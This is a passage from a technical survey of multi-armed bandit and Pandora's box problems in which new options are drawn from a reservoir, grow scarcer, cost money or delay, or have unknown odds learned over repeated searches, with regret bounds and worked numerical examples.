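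Their policy chooses the number of options in advance. If the horizon is known and $\beta$ is at least 1, the player draws about $T^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$ options at random and never looks at any others. She then gives each option a score equal to its average reward so far plus an allowance for uncertainty, and always pulls the one with the highest score. The allowance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2VE}{s}}+\frac{3E}{s},$$

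where $s$ is the number of times she has pulled the option, $V$ is the variance of its rewards so far, and $E$ sets how much she explores. With a fixed set of options $E$ has to grow like $\log T$, or an unlucky start could make her miss the best option for good. Here it can grow like $\log\log T$, because the reservoir contains many others nearly as good. If she doesn't know the horizon, she adds a new option whenever she has fewer than $t^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$ of them at time $t$. For a uniform reservoir, that means ten options after 100 pulls and 50 after 2,500.

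This gives regret of order $T^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, whenever $\beta$ is at least 1 or the best options never fail. In practice the logarithmic factors can be large. In Chan and Hu's simulations with uniform success rates, this policy had 1,204 failures in 10,000 pulls, more than six times as many as theirs. They note that it cannot reject weak options quickly. Waiting for a single long run also does worse when good options are rare. In a simulation with $\beta=2$, it had 903 failures in 10,000 pulls, compared with 600 for two targets and 575 for Chan and Hu's policy.

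Wang and colleagues couldn't settle the case where $\beta$ is below 1 and even the best options sometimes give poor rewards. Good options are then plentiful, but the player needs many pulls to tell the very good from the merely good. The policy guarantees regret of order $\sqrt T$ at most, which is larger than the lower bound. *An Adaptive Approach for Infinitely Many-armed Bandits under Generalized Rotting Constraints* (2024) still lists this gap as unresolved and attributes it to a lower bound that is too weak.

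### What she has to know about the supply

All these policies use some advance knowledge of the reservoir.

| Policy | What the player must know |
|---|---|
| Keep after a run of $\sqrt T$ | The horizon, and that success rates are uniform |
| Two targets | How common near-perfect options are, including $\beta$, and the horizon in the stronger version |
| Check after every failure | The same, and the horizon |
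| Fixed number of options, then highest score | $\beta$, the best possible average reward and the horizon |

A policy that plays option $i$ until it fails $i$ times in a row eventually achieves the highest success rate that the reservoir allows, whatever the reservoir is, so the player needs to know almost nothing about it. But Berry and colleagues calculate that, with a uniform reservoir, this policy succeeds on only 79 per cent of the first 500 pulls, while their own policies succeed on 92 per cent.

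Chan and Hu adapt their policy to a player who doesn't know the reservoir by estimating the target. The best target equals regret per period, so she estimates it as her total losses so far divided by $T$. This estimate starts too low and rises as losses accumulate, so she tries more options early on. She keeps all her options in play and takes a new one only when none meets the estimated target. In simulations, she had 172 failures in 10,000 pulls, compared with 162 when she knew the reservoir. For an idealised version, Chan and Hu calculate that not knowing the reservoir raises regret by 10 per cent when $\beta$ is 1 and by 24 per cent when it is 3, and never doubles it.

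They also tried this version on the time it took to fetch the home pages of 760 universities. With 1,300 attempts, it lost 124 milliseconds per attempt against the benchmark, slightly less than the 132 lost by POKER, an earlier method for large numbers of options. With 130 attempts, POKER did slightly better. Three standard rules that mix random choices with the best option so far each lost more than 400 milliseconds per attempt with 1,300 attempts.

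The estimate works because the player knows the highest reward she could get and assumes that some options come arbitrarily close to it. Without that knowledge, she can't tell whether an option that gives a reward of 0.5 is among the best or whether one option in 100 gives 0.6. She can find out only by trying hundreds of others, which is a waste if 0.5 is the best.

Ji and colleagues work out what this costs when $A$ out of $K$ options are equally good and all the rest are worse. The lowest worst-case regret, apart from logarithmic factors, is

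$$\frac{K-A}{\sqrt{KA}}\,\sqrt T.$$

When $A$ is small compared with $K$, a player who knows $A$ can achieve this by picking somewhat more than $K/A$ options at random and running a standard policy on those. She has to know $A$ at least roughly, because a policy that is nearly optimal for $A$ good options has a worst-case regret about $\sqrt{A/B}$ times the lowest possible when only $B$ options are good. For example, a policy suited to 100 good options has about ten times the lowest possible worst-case regret when only one is good.

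The difficulty disappears if only the final choice counts, as when someone tests designs before putting one into production. *Adaptive Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* (Pilliat, 2025) gives a policy for this case that doesn't require knowing how quality varies across the reservoir. At each time $t$, the player draws a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and considers only the first $t^U$ options in her list, some of which she may not have tried yet. She pulls the one with the highest optimistic estimate. When she must recommend an option, she chooses the one with the highest pessimistic estimate, so a few lucky results aren't enough for an option to be chosen. After 10,000 pulls, each new pull has a one-half chance of being limited to the first 100 options, which lets her test a few options thoroughly while still trying many others briefly.

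For the bounded reservoirs in earlier work, her recommendation is nearly as good as the best possible guarantee. But Pilliat's model has no acquisition fee, and the policy keeps trying new options at a high rate. In 10,000 pulls it would try about 2,000 options, which would cost 8,000 at 4 each.

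## When new options become scarcer, slower or dearer to replace

All these policies draw from a reservoir that never changes, so the hundredth option is as likely to be good as the first. Real supplies can get worse. For example, the best people on a freelance platform may leave if nobody hires them for a while. Fershtman and Pavan's search index handles a worsening supply when the searcher knows the odds, but a player who doesn't know them may keep drawing after the good options are gone.

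Kalvit and Zeevi (2022), in *Bandits with Dynamic Arm-acquisition Costs*, study this second player. The "cost" in the title is a fall in the chance that a newly drawn option is good, and she pays no fee. The reservoir holds two types of option, and the good type's average reward is higher by $\Delta$. In each period $t$ she either pulls an option she has used before or draws a new one, which is good with probability $a(t)$. She knows that there are two types, but not their average rewards, how $a(t)$ changes, or which type she has drawn. Each pull of a bad option adds $\Delta$ to her regret.

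### How fast a supply can dry up

Kalvit and Zeevi prove that regret can grow more slowly than the horizon only if the chances $a(1)+a(2)+\dots$ add up to infinity. Their proof gives the player an unfair advantage, which is that she sees at once which type she has drawn. Her best plan is then to draw in every period until she finds a good option and keep it. The chance that she never finds one is

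$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(1-a(t)\big),$$

and this is above zero whenever the $a(t)$ have a finite sum. She then runs a fixed risk of losing $\Delta$ in every period for ever, and a player who can't see the types does no better.

Suppose the option drawn in period $t$ is good with probability $a(t)=1/(t+1)^2$. The chance that the first $n$ draws are all bad is $\frac{n+2}{2(n+1)}$, which falls towards one half as $n$ grows. Someone who draws a new option every period until she finds a good one, and then keeps it, therefore has an even chance of never finding one. In 10,000 periods she pulls bad options about 5,000 times on average. If $a(t)=1/(t+1)$ instead, the chance that the first $n$ draws are all bad is $1/(n+1)$, which falls towards zero, so she eventually finds a good option. She then pulls bad options fewer than nine times on average in 10,000 periods.

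A real fee would end the hopeless search early. Suppose each draw costs 4, $\Delta$ is 0.5, and she knows that $a(t)=1/(t+1)^2$. A draw is worth its fee only while the product of 0.5, $a(t)$ and the number of periods left is more than 4. With 10,000 periods, that holds for the first 34 draws. By then she has a 48.6 per cent chance of having found a good option, and drawing in every remaining period would raise it only to 50 per cent.

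### Comparing options in pairs

A player who can't see the types has to test the options she draws. She learns little from testing one option alone, because she doesn't know how much reward a good one gives. Under Kalvit and Zeevi's policies, she therefore draws two options at a time and compares them. If their rewards seem to be the same, the two are probably of the same type, and she discards both, even though both may be good.

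The simpler policy requires knowing the horizon $n$ and a number $\delta$ no larger than the true gap. She pulls each option in a pair $2\ln n/\delta^2$ times. If their average rewards differ by at least $\delta$, she uses the one with the higher average for all remaining periods. Otherwise, she draws a new pair. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.5$, she pulls each option 74 times. If the true gap is exactly 0.5, a mixed pair meets the threshold only about half the time.

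The chance $a(t)$ that a new option is good falls while a learner tests earlier ones. If $a(t)=1/(t+1)$, a learner who can see each option's type almost always finds a good one within 10,000 periods. A learner who spends 148 pulls testing each pair draws only 67 more pairs after the first in that time, and the chance that any of them contains a good option is about 6 per cent. An infinite sum of $a(t)$ is therefore not quite enough when options have to be tested. Kalvit and Zeevi's guarantees require $a(t)$ to fall more slowly than $\ln t/t$.

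If $a(t)=c/t^{\gamma}$ with $\gamma$ below 1, the regret of the policy that commits grows at most like $(\ln n)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$. This bound is $\ln n$ for an unchanging supply ($\gamma=0$) and $(\ln n)^2$ for $\gamma=0.5$. When $\gamma$ is close to the critical value of 1, the bound is too weak to be useful at any realistic horizon. For $\gamma=0.9$ it is $(\ln n)^{10}$, which is larger than $n$ until $n$ reaches about $3\times10^{15}$.

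Their other policy needs neither the horizon nor the gap, and it never commits. Within a pair, the player pulls whichever option has the higher optimistic estimate. She keeps the pair as long as the difference between the two options' total rewards over their first $m$ pulls is at least $4\sqrt{m\ln m}$, where $m$ is the number of pulls of the less-used option. This difference grows roughly like $\sqrt m$ for two options of the same type and eventually drops below the threshold, but for a mixed pair it grows in proportion to $m$ and eventually stays above it. She also adds one random number from a standard normal distribution to each pair's difference, because otherwise rewards with a narrow range might never clear the threshold.

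The threshold is too high for practical use. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so after 22 pulls of each option the difference is at most 22, while the threshold is 33. The pair survives only if the random number adds at least 11, which happens less than once in $10^{27}$ pairs. Over any practical horizon, she would discard nearly every pair after a few pulls, including mixed pairs. Kalvit and Zeevi chose this threshold to simplify the exposition, and they note that a compulsory testing phase for each new pair would remove the tiny survival probability from their bound.

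Even apart from that, the bound is weaker because it grows like $\ln n/a(n)$, which for $\gamma=0.5$ is $\sqrt n\,\ln n$ instead of $(\ln n)^2$. Kalvit and Zeevi leave open whether a player who doesn't know the gap has to lose that much more.

In a second version of the model, good options become scarcer as she draws more options, not as time passes. The chance that a new option is good is $g(u)$, where $u$ is the number of options she has already drawn, and the sum of the $g(u)$ must again be infinite. She can test each pair for as long as she likes without making good options scarcer, so for $g(u)=c/(u+1)^{\gamma}$ with any $\gamma$ below 1, the regret of the policy that commits grows only like $\ln n$. A larger $\gamma$ in this range raises only the constant. With $c=0.5$, one factor in that constant rises from 8 at $\gamma=0$ to 64 at $\gamma=0.5$.

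### Paying and waiting for the next batch

Wei, Tewari and Cianfrocco (2024) attach an actual price and a wait to new options in *Contextual Bandits with Arm Request Costs and Delays*. The learner requests a set of options, pays $C$, and waits a time $S$ for it to arrive. She then sees some features of each option, such as a film's genre. She can use as many options from the set as she wants, each of which takes one unit of time, and then requests the next set. The sizes, features, charges and waits vary at random, but their odds don't change. (The 2025 revision, *Latency-Aware Contextual Bandit*, puts the emphasis on the waiting and adds an application to electron microscopy.)

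She wants the highest average reward per unit of time, $\Gamma$. If she knew the odds, she would use every option whose expected reward $\mu_i$ is at least $\Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ solves

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i\max(\mu_i-\Gamma,\,0)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[C]+\Gamma\,\mathbb{E}[S].$$

This is again Weitzman's equation, with the whole set treated as a single box. The fee now includes the earnings she gives up while waiting, $\Gamma$ per unit of time.

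Suppose each set holds ten options with expected rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Charge for a set | Wait for a set | Lowest expected reward worth using | Options used per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.553 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.382 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.296 | 7.0 |

The dearer or slower the next set is, the more of the current one she should use.

The same equation covers options that expire, the "mortal" bandits that Chakrabarti and colleagues studied in 2008. Suppose each option pays a fixed amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and lasts for $L$ uses on average. One use reveals what it pays, and new options are free. The best possible average reward is $\sqrt L/(\sqrt L+1)$, which is 0.76 for an average life of 10 uses and 0.91 for 100. Even the best policy's regret would grow in proportion to the horizon if it were measured against earning 1 in every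 period. Wei and colleagues therefore measure regret against the best average reward available to someone who knows the probabilities but faces the same charges and waits.

The learner starts with a guess at $\Gamma$. After each set, she checks whether the options she used were worth more than the charge plus the time they took, with time valued at her current estimate. She then moves the estimate up or down accordingly, in ever smaller steps. If she knows how features translate into rewards, her regret over a time $T$ is at most of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$. If she has to learn this too, and the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, she uses optimistic estimates of the rewards and her regret is at most of order $d\sqrt T\ln T$. This bound is about the same as when there is no charge for requesting options.

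Wei and colleagues ran both versions 2,000 times, on artificial data and on ratings of 3,461 films, and regret grew about as the theory predicts. They compared the two versions only with the optimal average reward because they knew of no earlier policy for the problem, so the experiments don't show how much reward a simpler rule would lose.

### Replacing workers who may not be free

*Sequential Hiring of Contingent Workers Through Learning-Based Optimization* (Lee, Chao and Duenyas, 2026) considers a firm that fills $m$ positions from a fixed pool of $k$ temporary workers. The firm sees the daily output of the workers it employs but not of the others. Each replacement costs $c$, and the newcomer may not be available for some days, during which the old worker stays on. The charge recurs, because the firm pays $c$ again to rehire a former worker.

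Their policy, DR-UCB, decides three things.

- **When to make changes.** The firm keeps its roster until the member with the fewest days on record has enough new ones. If that member had $N$ days at the last change, the firm waits until the total is $(\sqrt N+\sqrt\gamma)^2$. Starting from zero with $\gamma=4$, the successive totals are 4, 16, 36 and 64. Changes therefore become rarer, and a higher $\gamma$ spaces them out more.
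- **Whom to employ.** It picks the workers with the highest optimistic estimates, provided that the possible gain over the remaining days covers the fees. With a fee of 5, a replacement has to promise at least 0.1 a day when 50 days are left and 0.5 a day when 10 are left.
- **Who makes way for whom.** Newcomers arrive on different days, so the firm may work for a while with a roster it never intended. DR-UCB pairs the strongest newcomer with the strongest leaver, the second strongest with the second strongest, and so on, which keeps these temporary rosters from varying too much.

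Lee and colleagues prove that worst-case regret is at most of order $\sqrt{mkT\ln T}$ plus terms that grow much more slowly with $T$, and that no policy can do better than order $\sqrt{mkT}$. The fee and the delay appear only in the slower-growing terms, but for those terms to be negligible, the fee plus the average delay has to be below roughly $(T/mk)^{1/4}$. With 10 positions, 25 workers, a fee of 5 and an average delay of three days, $T$ has to be about a million days, ignoring constant factors.

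The evidence for realistic horizons therefore comes from simulation. Lee and colleagues simulated 250 firms using the same numbers, with output in thousands of dollars, so replacing one worker costs about ten days of an average worker's output. The table shows each policy's loss after a year as a share of what the firm would have earned if it had known the best workers from the start.

| Policy | Loss with 10 positions | Loss with 20 positions |
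|---|---|---|
| DR-UCB | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| A 1990 policy for switching costs, with changes on fixed dates | 21.9% | 8.2% |
| Interviews, then trials of 90 days | 26.9% | 11.5% |
| Interviews only | 33.9% | 15.9% |
| Always the highest optimistic estimates, ignoring the fee | 38.6% | 16.0% |

With five positions the lead is smaller, at 29.3 per cent against 33.0 for the trials. The comparison also favours DR-UCB somewhat, because Lee and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ to the fee, the delay and the size of the pool, while the two rival learning policies do not adjust for the fee's size. The timing rule accounts for most of the gain. Replacing it with a fixed calendar raised regret after a year from 407 to 485, while dropping the check on whether a replacement could repay its fee raised regret to 431.

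Longer delays helped the two rival learning policies, which both replace workers too often. A request lapses if it involves someone who is already part of a pending replacement, so a longer delay cancelled more of their requests and saved the fees. Lee and colleagues conclude that a firm that changes staff too often could lose money by speeding up its hiring.

### Newcomers that arrive unasked

Users of a question-and-answer site post new answers without the site buying or requesting them. The site has to decide which answers to show to enough readers to find out whether they are good. *Ballooning Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ghalme, Dhamal and colleagues, 2021) models this as a set of options that grows by at most one per period and never shrinks. It measures regret in each period against the best option that has arrived by then.

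Standard policies fail here because they try every option at least once. If a newcomer arrives in every period, the player uses every pull on a newcomer, even if the first option was the best. Ignoring some newcomers doesn't always help. Ghalme and colleagues prove that if the best option is equally likely to arrive at any time, every policy can have regret that grows in proportion to the horizon. In their example, one option succeeds slightly more than half the time and all the others exactly half the time. If the player needs 20 pulls on average to reject an ordinary option, she can test at most one newcomer in 20 and will probably never test the best one.

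She can do better if the best option tends to come early. If the chance that it arrives after period $t$ is at most $t^{-\beta}$, Ghalme and colleagues' policy runs a standard bandit policy on the first $T^{1/(1+2\beta)}$ arrivals and ignores the rest. Its regret is at most of order $T^{(1+\beta)/(1+2\beta)}$. With 10,000 periods and $\beta=1$, she tries 22 options and has at most a 5 per cent chance of missing the best. With $\beta=0.5$, she tries 100 and the chance is at most 10 per cent. If the chance of a late arrival falls exponentially, regret grows only like $\sqrt{T\ln T}$. In simulations of up to a million periods, regret grew at close to these rates. For $\beta=0.25$, it grew like $T^{0.80}$, compared with a bound of $T^{0.83}$.

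If most options arrive early and later arrivals are no better on average, the best option also tends to arrive early. Ghalme and colleagues found this pattern in Stack Exchange answers and in Amazon reviews of most products, but not in reviews of gift cards or of cell phones and accessories. A fee for each new option would be another reason to ignore late arrivals.

*Graph Feedback Bandits on Similar Arms* (2025) offers another way to limit the testing. If the player knows that a newcomer resembles an option she has already judged, she doesn't have to test it separately, so she may need to test far fewer newcomers than arrive. The policy in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Arriving Arms* (2026) revises the set of options it compares as newcomers arrive. As in Ghalme and colleagues' model, the benchmark is the best option available at the time.

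## Learning the odds over repeated searches

Weitzman's searcher knows the odds for every box before she opens any. Someone who buys the same item every week from the same ten shops may know nothing about the shops at first, but she can learn their odds by searching repeatedly.

Suppose a searcher faces the same $n$ boxes in each of $T$ rounds. In every round, each box holds a new prize, drawn independently from odds that never change. She pays $c_i$ each time she opens box $i$, even if she opened it in an earlier round, and at the end of each round she takes the best prize she found that round. She knows the fees but not the odds. (She could learn unknown fees by opening each box once, as Gatmiry, Kesselheim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bandit Algorithms for Prophet Inequality and Pandora's Box*.) The bounds below assume that prizes and fees lie between 0 and 1.

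The benchmark is a searcher who knows the true odds, follows Weitzman's rule in every round and pays the same fees. If she nets $V$ per round on average, the learner's regret is

$$TV-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\text{best prize found in round }t-\text{fees paid in round }t\big)\Big].$$

After each round, the learner has seen only the prizes in the boxes she opened, which is called semi-bandit feedback. She can't just decide to observe the seventh box on her list, because she may find a prize good enough to stop before she gets there.

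There are far too many possible search plans for her to treat each one as an arm and run a standard bandit policy. Ten boxes can be opened in 3,628,800 orders, even without counting her choices of when to stop. With that many arms and 10,000 rounds, the usual $\sqrt{KT}$ regret bound is about 190,000, while a searcher who never opened a box would lose at most 10,000.

### Why she should overrate the boxes

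The obvious method is for the searcher to open every box once and then, in each round, apply Weitzman's rule as if the frequencies she has recorded were the true odds. Suppose she does this with boxes A and B from the research example, where B costs 20 to open and holds 240 one time in five.

Her first look at B shows an empty box with probability 0.8. If it does, she estimates B's chance of a prize as zero and never opens it again, so she makes no observations that could correct her mistake. She opens only A and nets 62.5 per round instead of 78, a loss of 15.5 in every later round.

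The opposite mistake, overestimating B, corrects itself. Suppose B holds 240 only one time in 20, and she opens it first because she thinks the odds are better. She nets 51.4 per round instead of 62.5, but she keeps finding B empty and lowers her estimate until she stops opening it.

She could also open every box for a fixed number of rounds, $m$, and then rely on those records in every later round. The trial phase costs up to about $nm$ in fees, and afterwards her regret is about $\sqrt{n/m}$ per round. With the best choice of $m$, her total regret grows like $(nT)^{2/3}$. The plan's weakness is that she opens the worst boxes as often as the best ones during the trial.

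### The method step by step

Agarwal, Ghuge and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-Bandit Learning for Monotone Stochastic Optimization*, combine learning and searching in every round. For Pandora's boxes, their method works like this:

1. Open every box once, over the first few rounds.
2. For each box, estimate the odds from the record. After $m$ openings, each prize seen counts with probability $1/m$.
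3. Make the estimate optimistic by moving some probability from the lowest prizes to the highest possible prize. The amount shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$.
4. Compute each box's reservation value from the optimistic odds, and follow Weitzman's rule for this round.
5. Add the prizes in the opened boxes to the record, and go back to step 2.

In an ordinary bandit problem, an optimistic player adds an allowance to each arm's average reward. That isn't enough here, because a reservation value depends on the chances of very good prizes. The shift in step 3 has to be large enough that, with high probability, the optimistic odds *stochastically dominate* the true ones, meaning that for every amount $x$, the optimistic chance of a prize of at least $x$ is no lower than the true chance.

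### Why optimism is safe

The method relies on *strong monotonicity*, which means that a rule computed for worse odds does at least as well when the odds are better. Guo and colleagues proved in 2021 that Pandora's problem has this property, and there is a short proof using the capped values from Weitzman's problem.

Take a searcher who uses reservation values $z_i$ computed from some odds, whatever the true odds are. She still takes any prize that exceeds its box's $z_i$, so her average net payoff is

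$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i\min(v_i,z_i)\big]+\sum_i Q_i\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v_i-z_i,0)\big]-c_i\Big),$$

where $Q_i$ is the probability that she opens box $i$. If the true odds are the ones she used, every term in the sum is zero, by the definition of the reservation value. If the true odds are better, none of those terms is negative, and the first part is at least as large as before.

In the research example, the rule computed for a 0.2 chance of a payoff of 240 earns an average of 78 after search costs. If the chance is really 0.3, the same rule earns an average of 95.75.

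Now write $V(E,D)$ for the average net payoff of the rule computed for odds $E$ when the true odds are $D$. If $E$ is the learner's optimistic estimate, then

$$V(D,D)\;\le\;V(D,E)\;\le\;V(E,E).$$

The first step follows from strong monotonicity, and the second holds because the rule computed for $E$ is the best one under $E$. Her regret in the round, $V(D,D)-V(E,D)$, is therefore at most $V(E,E)-V(E,D)$, the difference between the value she expects from her rule and the value it actually gives.

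Only the boxes she opens can disappoint her, and those are the boxes she learns about. Agarwal and colleagues prove that her disappointment in a round is at most

$$(\text{range of possible payoffs})\times\sum_i Q_i\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the error in her estimate for box $i$. A box that she hardly ever reaches may remain poorly known, but it also hardly ever costs her anything. When she opens a box for the $m$th time, its error is about $1/\sqrt m$, and these errors add up to at most $2\sqrt T$ over all the rounds. With $n$ boxes the total grows like $n\sqrt T$.

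For Pandora's problem, the full bound is of order $n(C+U)\sqrt{T\ln T}$, where $C$ is the sum of the fees and $U$ is the highest possible prize. The same bound holds when some boxes are locked and exactly one other box unlocks each of them, since an optimal rule is known for that case too.

### From $n^{5.5}$ to $\sqrt n$

Gatmiry and colleagues had already shown that regret can grow like $\sqrt T$ when the learner sees much less. In their model, she sets the instructions for each round's search but is told only her net payoff, not which boxes were opened or what any of them held.

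She keeps an interval of plausible values for each box's reservation value, because she can't estimate the odds directly from these totals without losing a lot of payoff. She works in phases, and in each phase she uses only instructions that fit her current intervals, which limits how much she can lose in any round. By comparing average payoffs at the ends of the intervals, she narrows them enough to halve that limit.

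The resulting regret bound is of order $n^{5.5}\sqrt T\ln T$. With ten boxes, and ignoring the logarithm, the bound drops below the loss from never opening a box only after $n^{11}$, or 100 billion, rounds. The result is valuable for its $\sqrt T$ rate, which isn't guaranteed with so little information. For example, a seller who posts a price to one buyer per round and sees only the revenue must have regret of order at least $T^{2/3}$.

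Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Regret and Contextual Linear Extension for Pandora's Box and Prophet Inequality*, return to the learner who sees inside the boxes she opens, and lower the bound from $n\sqrt T$ to $\sqrt{nT}$, apart from logarithms. Their algorithm follows the same five steps but shifts the odds differently. Let $F(x)$ be the share of a box's observed prizes that are at most $x$. For every $x$ below the highest possible prize, they replace it with

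$$\max\left\{0,\;F(x)-\sqrt{\frac{2F(x)\big(1-F(x)\big)L}{m}}-\frac Lm\right\},\qquad L=4\ln(2nT^3).$$

This shift is small where $F(x)$ is close to 1, so the learner doesn't exaggerate the chance of a rare, excellent prize as much.

The finer shift helps because of how a search ends. The learner may open all ten boxes in a round, but she stops at only one of them and keeps one prize. If she misjudges a box's high prizes, this matters mainly when the prize would end the search, and the chances of stopping at each box add up to at most 1. If she misjudges its low prizes, this matters only when everything she found earlier was lower still. Liu and colleagues use these facts to show that her regret in a round is of order

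$$\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{Q_i}{m_i}}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\sum_i\frac{Q_i}{\sqrt{m_i}},$$

where $m_i$ is the number of times she has opened box $i$. If she always opens ten boxes and has opened each of them $m$ times, the first expression is $3.2/\sqrt m$ and the second is $10/\sqrt m$. Over all the rounds, the terms $1/m$ for one box add up to only about $\ln T$, which gives a total of order $\sqrt{T\times n\ln T}$.

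They also remove the factor $C+U$. Raising the prize in one box by some amount changes her net payoff by at most that amount, however high the fees are, so the fees don't multiply her estimation errors.

The table compares the bounds for ten boxes and 10,000 rounds, without constants, logarithms or the factor $C+U$.

| Method | What the learner sees | Regret grows like | $n=10$, $T=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
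| Gatmiry and colleagues | Her net payoff | $n^{5.5}\sqrt T$ | 31.6 million |
| Never opening a box | Nothing | $T$ | 10,000 |
| Fixed trial phase | Prizes in opened boxes | $(nT)^{2/3}$ | 2,154 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Prizes in opened boxes | $n\sqrt T$ | 1,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Prizes in opened boxes | $\sqrt{nT}$ | 316 |

Although 316 is about a third of 1,000, the better bound requires only a tenth as many rounds to reach a given average regret. An average of 0.03 per round takes about 10,000 rounds under the better bound and 100,000 under the other. The ratio between these round counts always equals the number of boxes.

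But the omitted constants are large. The next table shows the probability each method would assign to the top prize when a box holds either that prize or nothing, again with ten boxes and 10,000 rounds.

| Times opened | Full one time in five: simple shift | Full one time in five: finer shift | Always empty: simple shift | Always empty: finer shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
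| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

With the finer shift, the learner assumes a box is certain to hold the top prize until she has opened it 123 times, whatever she has found in it. At this horizon, the finer shift is tighter only for prizes that almost never turn up, and only after about 1,000 openings. The $\sqrt{nT}$ bound therefore describes how regret grows, but 316 isn't a forecast of her losses over 10,000 rounds.

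### Why nobody can do better than $\sqrt{nT}$

Suppose a box costs 0.5 to open and holds a prize of 1 with probability slightly above or slightly below one half. The searcher should open it in every round in the first case and never in the second. Suppose also that she sees for free after each round whether the box was full, and opens it whenever it has been full more than half the time so far.

If the chance is 0.6 or 0.4, she soon finds out which it is and loses about 1.3 in total. If it is 0.501 or 0.499, she is wrong nearly half the time, but each mistake loses her only 0.001, so she loses about 4.5 in 10,000 rounds. The loss is largest when the gap between the chance and 0.5 is somewhere between these two. With 0.51 or 0.49, for example, she makes the wrong choice in about 1,150 rounds and loses about 12. Over $T$ rounds, the loss is largest when the gap is of order $1/\sqrt T$, because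 a gap of that size takes about $T$ rounds to detect, and the loss is then of order $\sqrt T$.

Guo and colleagues showed that, with $n$ boxes, finding a rule within $\varepsilon$ of the best one can take about $n/\varepsilon^2$ rounds of observations. Gatmiry and colleagues use this result to derive a lower bound on regret of order $\sqrt{nT}$. The bound applies even to a learner who sees inside every box after every round, so seeing only the opened boxes doesn't change how regret grows, apart from logarithmic factors.

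### Beyond boxes

Optimism works for many other problems in which someone pays or commits resources to learn the values of independent unknowns. Two papers from October 2026 extend the $\sqrt{nT}$ rate to every strongly monotone problem: Hu and Ghuge's *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Monotone Stochastic Optimization under Semi-Bandit Feedback* and Zhuo and Nagarajan's *Near-Optimal Regret for Semi-Bandit Learning of Monotone Stochastic Problems*.

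Both use the *Hellinger distance* $H$ between two sets of odds. If the odds give outcome $j$ the probabilities $p_j$ and $q_j$, then

$$H^2=\tfrac12\sum_j\big(\sqrt{p_j}-\sqrt{q_j}\big)^2.$$

The squared distances for separate boxes add up along a search, each weighted by the chance that she opens that box, even though her choice of the next box depends on what she has seen. After $m$ observations, a suitable optimistic estimate has a squared distance of about $1/m$ from the truth. This gives the same sum under the square root as Liu and colleagues' bound, without any argument specific to boxes. Their bound is still stronger for Pandora's problem, because the general bounds keep the range of possible payoffs as a factor, and in that problem the range includes the total fees.

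Hu and Ghuge also show that the simple shift can't reach the better rate on some of these problems. In their example, a gambler sees $n$ offers in turn and must accept or refuse each on sight, as in the prophet inequality. The first is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the later ones are nearly worthless. Under the simple shift, she gives each later offer a chance of at least $1/n$ of being worth 1, so she puts the chance that at least one of them is worth 1 at one half or more. She therefore refuses any first offer below 0.5 in every round. Over about $n^2$ rounds, she loses at least $1/16$ per round on average, however large $n$ is.

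Some problems are only *weakly* monotone. Better odds never lower the best achievable payoff, but a rule computed for worse odds may do worse under better ones. Zhuo and Nagarajan prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{nkT}$ for these problems when each unknown has at most $k$ possible values. Hu and Ghuge get $n^{3/4}\sqrt T$ for any number of values, as long as the payoff doesn't rise and fall too much as a value changes. If the problem is too hard to solve exactly even with known odds, the learner can use an approximate rule and measure her regret against that rule's guarantee.

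*Beyond Monotonicity* (Harada, Kawase and Sumita, 2026) drops the monotonicity assumption altogether. In one example, a tester pays to test three components until she knows whether most of them work. She hopes the second result matches the first, because two matching results settle the question, so no single set of odds is optimistic both when the first component works and when it fails.

Their learner therefore works backwards through all the situations she might reach, using in each one the most favourable odds consistent with her records. Her regret is of order $\sqrt{ST}$, where $S$ measures how irregularly her prospects depend on each unknown. Precisely, $S$ is the sum, over the unknowns, of the number of separate intervals needed to describe which values leave her prospects above any given level. Each of Pandora's boxes counts as one interval, so $S=n$. Harada and colleagues prove a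 matching lower bound. The number of situations can grow exponentially with $n$, so the backward calculation is fast only for some problems.

### Prizes that depend on visible features

The odds may also change from round to round in ways the searcher can partly foresee. For example, a shop's prices may depend on the product a shopper wants or on the time of year. *Contextual Pandora's Box* (Atsidakou, Caramanis and colleagues, 2022) studies a shopper who sees some features of each box before each round and wants to keep the price she pays plus her fees low. It assumes only that the features determine each box's reservation price through a fixed formula with unknown weights, so the odds can otherwise be completely different in every round.

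She can learn the weights without estimating any odds. The reservation price is the value of $\sigma$ that minimises the average of

$$\tfrac12\max(\sigma-v,0)^2-c\,(\sigma-v),$$

where $v$ is the price in the box, because the slope of this average, $\mathbb{E}[\max(\sigma-v,0)]-c$, is zero at the reservation price. She can therefore treat the problem as a regression with an unusual penalty for errors. If the regression has regret $r(T)$, her search has regret of at most $2n\sqrt{T\,r(T)}$.

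Liu and colleagues calculate that this comes to order $nT^{5/6}$ when the formula is linear and she sees only the prizes in the boxes she opens. Their own bound is $nd\sqrt T$ with $d$ features, but it makes the stronger assumption that each prize is a weighted sum of the features plus noise whose odds never change. At 10,000 rounds, $T^{5/6}$ is 2,154 and $\sqrt T$ is 100, so their bound is better with up to about 21 features. They don't know whether it is the best possible.

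The learner adjusts old observations to today's features. Suppose a box once held 0.45 when its features predicted an average of 0.40, and today's features predict 0.60. The old observation then counts as $0.45-0.40+0.60=0.65$. If both averages are uncertain by 0.02, the learner optimistically uses the low end of the old average and the high end of today's, so the observation counts as $0.45-0.38+0.62=0.69$.

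### Prizes set by an adversary

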